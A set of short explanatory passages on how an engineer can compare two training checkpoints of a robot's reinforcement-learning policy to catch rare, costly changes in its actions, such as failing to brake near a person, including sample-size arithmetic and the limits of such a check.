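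An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this. If the return of a normal trip has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 trips has a standard error of 0.1, which is four times the expected loss. There is also a 95% chance that the person never steps out during those trips.

The total isn't enough either, since a loss of 0.025 per trip looks negligible. The engineer should also limit the loss from any single switch, however rare, and reject B because of the braking decision.

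Once the engineer has found the state, a few replays are enough to detect a loss of 50, but if each replay has a standard deviation of 1, detecting a loss of 0.005 at two standard errors takes about 320,000 pairs of independent replays. Estimating the loss from the network's own Q-values would take much less computation, but errors in those values may have caused the switch.

The main weakness of the check is that it can miss rare states. The situation with the person has a 61% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trips with B, and it takes about 6,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The engineer should therefore add dangerous situations by hand, for example from records of near-accidents, and estimate their frequency separately.

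The visits must also come from B, not A. If a switch early in a trip sends the robot down an aisle that A never uses, A's trips include no states from that aisle, and the comparison would miss every mistake B makes there.

Even a thorough comparison would miss some problems. If both checkpoints fail to brake in some situation, no action has switched, so the comparison won't reveal the failure. It also can't detect harm that the reward leaves out, or failures in conditions that the simulator doesn't reproduce. It covers only this pair of checkpoints, so if training continues, the engineer has to repeat it for any later checkpoint that is deployed.
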